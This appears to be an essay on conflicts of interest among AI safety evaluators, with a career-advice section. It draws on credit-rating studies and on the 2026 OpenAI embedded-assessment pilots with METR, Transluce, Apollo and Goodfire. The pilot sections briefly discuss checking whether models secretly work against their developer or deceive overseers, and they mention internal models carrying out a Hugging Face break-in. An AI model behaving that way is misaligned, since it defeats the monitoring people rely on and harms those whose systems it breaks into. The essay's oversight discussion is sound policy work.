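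Credit ratings may be a closer parallel, since rating agencies also publish their judgements and depend on their reputations. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

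S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. They rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a good rating. The higher ratings saved about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Both agencies were businesses before and after the switch, so this effect, too, came from who paid rather than from legal form.

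A higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a 2014 study of the same period, found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. It argues that a contract with the issuer should help the agency get private information. Both findings could be right if agencies learned more from their clients but also inflated ratings for the most valuable ones.

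This is a good argument for letting developers pay, because an AI evaluator also needs private information. But METR has obtained a lot of it without charging, so developers don't seem to require a commercial contract before sharing it.

Making someone else pay can create a different bias. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want these riskier bonds but face rules that make badly rated ones expensive to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings. Similarly, a hospital that has already built a service around an AI model may not want to pay for bad news about it.

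The main lesson for AI is that paying customers can shift an evaluator's judgement slightly without making its work worthless. Researchers could detect a shift of a fifth of a category because two agencies had graded the same bonds on comparable scales. AI evaluators write long reports about different questions, so a shift that small in their wording would be almost impossible to spot.

### Products, investors and buyers

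Apollo Research wants to sell its monitoring tools first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", some of which it also evaluates. On November 16, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. The same page advertises Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product.

Part of the team's job is to judge whether OpenAI could detect a model secretly working against it. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring is weak would give OpenAI a reason to buy a better monitor, such as Apollo's Watcher. Apollo could therefore be tempted to judge too harshly to win the sale. If OpenAI became a Watcher customer, Apollo could be tempted to be too lenient to avoid upsetting it.

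Apollo Research keeps its product team separate from its researchers, which should help keep its evaluations independent. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. But this rule works best for personal investments, such as shares in OpenAI. If OpenAI became a customer for Apollo's product, Watcher, everyone who held Apollo shares would gain a little from keeping OpenAI happy, and Apollo could hardly bar them all.

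Investors also bring conflicts of interest. Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire was its first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Menlo led the round and had already backed Goodfire through a fund it runs with Anthropic, and one of Menlo's investors joined Goodfire's board. This isn't the same as Anthropic controlling Goodfire, but rules that cover only a developer's own board seat would miss the connection.

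There is some evidence that a rating agency's owners affect its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied 2001 to 2010, when two large shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to bonds from important companies in which those shareholders had invested. The effect grew with the size and duration of their holdings. The researchers could not explain it by differences between the issuers or by Moody's having better information.

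The finding is most relevant to whether Goodfire could assess Anthropic fairly. It gives less reason to expect unfairness to OpenAI, since being generous to owners' investments, as Moody's was, is different from being harsh to their rivals. OpenAI also chose Goodfire when it could have learned from public announcements that Anthropic was an investor.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for 5 billion dollars or more, at least four times Goodfire's valuation of 1.25 billion dollars. Investors in young companies usually make their money when someone buys the company or it goes public, and the frontier developers are among the few companies that both want an evaluator's expertise and can pay billions for it. An evaluator may therefore want to impress a developer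 that pays it no fees. A charity has no shares to sell, so it lacks this incentive, though a developer can still hire away its staff.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. "Valuable" could refer to its mission, its share price or both. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's current role looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings. If so, the arrangement may be useful to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't count it as independent oversight.

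### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry-wide levy, a fund run by a regulator, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. It recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence about which would work best. A fund also has to cover the real cost of the work. The Gujarat researchers paid auditors 45,000 rupees in the first year, nearly twice the usual price. And whoever runs the fund becomes very powerful, because every evaluator would have to please that one client instead of several.

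The paper focuses particularly on insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. This gives them a good reason to assess ordinary accidents accurately, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or when it goes bankrupt. An insurer could rationally pay for careful tests of everyday failures and neglect the disasters that worry METR and Apollo most.

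A third body could also choose the evaluator, which would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one. Gujarat could assign auditors by lottery because dozens of audit firms did roughly the same job. AI has few qualified evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might send experts in biological weapons to investigate deception. The third body would have to match evaluators to tasks, and its choices would then attract lobbying. Developers would also have less say over who sees their secrets, and the same evaluators work for their competitors.

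Limits on evaluators' other business would deal with conflicts such as Apollo's. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors avoid depending heavily on one client and keep a strict boundary between audits and other services, such as consulting. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act already restricts what else accountants can sell to companies they audit. A similar rule for AI might force Apollo to choose, for each developer, between evaluating it and selling it Watcher. Apollo would lose revenue either way, and the developer might lose access to a good safety tool.

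The limits can also conflict. There are so few frontier developers to audit that an evaluator needs other income to keep any one developer below 10% or 15% of its fees, and the paper acknowledges that a higher threshold may be necessary. If that income has to come from outside the frontier developers, evaluators may spend much of their time on less dangerous systems.

The paper's rules for individuals are similar compromises. Lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a waiting period, but recent employees could still help as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. A complete ban would be cleaner, but many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them.

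Someone also has to check the auditors, as the college technicians did in Gujarat. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that the United States created to oversee accountants after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit would need experts who could otherwise evaluate models, and it might approve tidy paperwork more readily than unusual but revealing research.

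The paper, published in January, called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. SB 315 instead requires developers to hire their own auditors. Without further rules on who chooses and pays them, Illinois will start in 2028 with the same basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

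## What staff can see, publish and earn at each kind of evaluator

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to pilots in which four evaluators would work with its internal systems. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Apollo Research and Goodfire are companies. Because all four dealt with the same developer in the same month, the pilots are the closest comparison available of what nonprofit and for-profit evaluators get from a developer. They also show job seekers what work at these evaluators can be like.

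### The four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different task for each evaluator. The table summarises the plans, mostly from OpenAI's descriptions as Mowshowitz quotes them.

| Evaluator | Legal form | What it assesses | Planned access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
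| Transluce | Nonprofit | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many past transcripts |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
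| Goodfire | Company | What happens inside models, to help OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves along the way.)

Apollo's six people would put in about 100 weeks of work over four months, compared with three weeks for METR's first embedded assessment. Transluce has six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating for more access while it writes its first report.

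Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR doesn't charge developers either.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before showing them its secrets, but this also gives OpenAI some influence over who examines it. A developer could reject a well-known critic by claiming that they have a conflict of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

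### What the evaluators may publish

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which seems a more serious restriction than the first. If it found that such a model deceived its overseers, the public wouldn't learn of this from the report, even though internal models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI, and Transluce can also take complaints there.

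Apollo plans two public reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule is a reasonable compromise for factual details, which OpenAI can check. It works less well for an employee's opinion that managers ignore warnings, since OpenAI is unlikely to confirm that and Apollo may have no other way to prove it.

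Redactions can matter even when they don't change the conclusions. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The review originally compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the edit and kept its conclusions, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI responds to advice.

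### Less than an employee sees

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics soon pointed out that the pilots didn't provide it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

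This matters because staff can tell an evaluator where to look. An outsider who sees only the documents they request will struggle to find a problem they haven't thought of, and an employee who knows of one might not report it while the company is listening. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Those are fair reasons to start small, but evaluators still don't have the access an employee has. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable.

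Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. Tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo then accepted a pilot whose terms Apollo said fell short of a credible embedded evaluation.

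The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what looked to OpenAI like an attempt to influence its decision during negotiations. Nightingale sided with Apollo and thought the access was too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. Talks continue, so Apollo may still get more access.

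Apollo has investors and a monitoring product that OpenAI might buy, yet it complained publicly about its access within three weeks of announcing the pilot. This suggests that commercial evaluators don't always keep quiet to please a developer. It's weaker evidence that they would be as open about their findings, because Apollo had no results to report yet. Apollo also had a commercial reason to complain, since publishing a thin report under its own name would damage its business.

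### Legal form or task?

The terms seem to depend more on the task than on legal form. Apollo's arrangement is much closer to Transluce's than to Goodfire's. Apollo and Transluce both promise public reports that explain what they couldn't assess, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings as it goes. Apollo needs longer than Transluce because it must answer four questions across training, testing and internal use, while Transluce is reviewing one set of tests. Both nonprofits choose to refuse OpenAI's money, though some other charities charge developers.

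Four cases are too few to settle the question, because if OpenAI had picked two of the four at random for some favourable term, the two would have shared a legal form a third of the time. Even 40 pilots like these wouldn't be enough to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of OpenAI's choices, because OpenAI chose both the evaluators and the tasks.

### Pay and equity

Although METR is a charity, it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. It also matches staff retirement contributions in full up to 8% of salary, which would be worth up to $20,000 a year to someone earning $250,000. Other benefits include 21 weeks of parental leave.

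A charity has no shares to give its staff, and shares can be worth far more than salary. A researcher who owns 0.1% of an evaluator valued at $1.25 billion, Goodfire's last reported valuation, has a stake worth $1.25 million on paper. If a developer bought the company for $5 billion, roughly the price OpenAI reportedly considered for Goodfire, the stake would bring in $5 million before tax and if no new shares were issued. Many young companies never reach such a sale, which is a reason for a candidate to value the shares well below the paper figure.

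The shares also affect the researcher's judgement. In this example, the researcher would gain 3.75 million dollars from a sale that only a few companies could afford, most of them developers that the evaluator might have to criticise. But if customers value honesty, shareholders also have a reason to protect the evaluator's reputation. And someone who must stay several years to earn all their shares is less likely to leave for the developer they are evaluating.

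Candidates who own shares in a developer should check an evaluator's rules on shareholdings before accepting an offer. Under Apollo's rules, a new recruit who still held OpenAI shares would have to sell them, which could be expensive, or work on other developers.

### Job security and choice of work

METR has plenty of money for now, but its staff depend on donors who may change their priorities. An evaluator with investors can spend more than it earns, but it has to show growth before its next funding round. Assurance firms such as Schellman probably offer the steadiest work, because clients need to renew their security certificates. But their staff check clients against an existing standard, so they have little room to choose research questions.

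METR offers more freedom of this kind. Even when working inside OpenAI, it is due to set its own priorities within the agreed training run. At Apollo, the freedom probably depends on whether someone joins the product team or the research team.

Jobs at nonprofits can also involve product work. Transluce, a nonprofit, maintains Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and lists it under "Products" on its website. Building a tool for other researchers may be an excellent job, but someone who wants to investigate models should ask how much of the week they would spend on the tool.

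### Moving between evaluators and developers

Evaluators and developers want many of the same skills, so a job at one is good preparation for a job at the other. Someone who has trained models at OpenAI knows where the problems are likely to be, and an evaluator who moves to OpenAI may improve its safety work from inside. Either job is therefore less risky for a candidate who isn't sure which would suit them.

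The same moves create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The experience was clearly relevant to the report, but it could also make someone more forgiving of work they had helped with.

Job talks, like those between a METR evaluator and Anthropic, are worse, because the reward is still to come. Suppose accepting a developer's offer would earn an evaluator 2 million dollars more over four years, mostly in shares, than staying. If a harsh report lowered the chance of an offer from 50% to 40%, it would cost the evaluator an expected 200,000 dollars. It would cost their employer nothing, so a policy that covered only the organisation's income would not address the problem.

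METR was right to disclose the talks, but readers still can't tell whether the talks affected the assessment. The simplest remedy is to take people off an assessment as soon as they start talking to the developer about a job. If the team is too small for that, METR could adapt a rule that Bak-Coleman cites from two American heart associations. They let panel members with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator in job talks could run experiments but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

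Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer, would be a stronger safeguard. OpenAI includes them in its protocols for the pilots. A long wait would reassure outsiders most, but it would put off candidates who hope to work at a developer later. An evaluator could reduce this problem by paying people during the wait.

### Does evaluation mainly help the developers?

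Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think nobody should take these jobs, at a nonprofit or a company. They argue that finding a dangerous ability protects nobody unless something then stops the developer, and that the law rarely does. They also object that evaluation makes outsiders show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. Developers get expert testing, often at donors' expense, and can point to it when critics call for regulation. People who could have campaigned for that regulation run tests instead.

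OpenAI's behaviour gives this objection some support. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting evaluators such as Apollo. An evaluator with poor access could do harm by making voluntary oversight look adequate.

The best reply is that regulation needs people who can tell whether a developer is complying, and they take years to train. Illinois will need them in 2028. Without evaluators, developers could argue even more easily that nobody outside is competent to check them. Evaluators' findings can also strengthen the case for regulation. NPR reports that METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research raised concern in the field about AI building more powerful AI, and that some people are calling for new rules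 against the practice.

This reply works best for evaluators who publish unwelcome findings and say clearly when they lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. It works less well for those who mainly help a developer debug its models, though that may still make the models safer. Someone who thinks a ban is achievable soon may reasonably prefer to campaign for one, but a person who expects developers to continue either way has a stronger reason to join a good evaluator.

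### Questions for an employer

1. Can a developer block your reports, and can you tell readers what it removed? Be wary if the employer says that this has never been a problem but won't describe the agreement.

2. Which published finding did a developer most dislike, and what happened afterwards? An established evaluator that can't think of one may be choosing easy questions or softening its answers.

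3. When did you last refuse to give a verdict? Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long, according to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. An employer that regularly gets a few days and always reaches a conclusion is probably claiming too much.

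4. If your most important developer or donor left tomorrow, how long could you pay everyone? "They would never leave" is a worse answer than "nine months".

5. Who chooses what I work on, and how much of my time will go to products? It's a bad sign if the research team's priorities change whenever a large customer asks for something.

6. What shares may I hold, including yours, and which assessments would they keep me off? An employer that leaves this to each person's conscience hasn't thought about it enough.

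7. What happens if a developer offers me a job while I'm evaluating it? The worrying answer is that you would simply mention it in the report.

8. If I find something dangerous, who can I tell? Transluce's staff can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. You should worry if the only person you can tell is the developer's employee who arranged the assessment.
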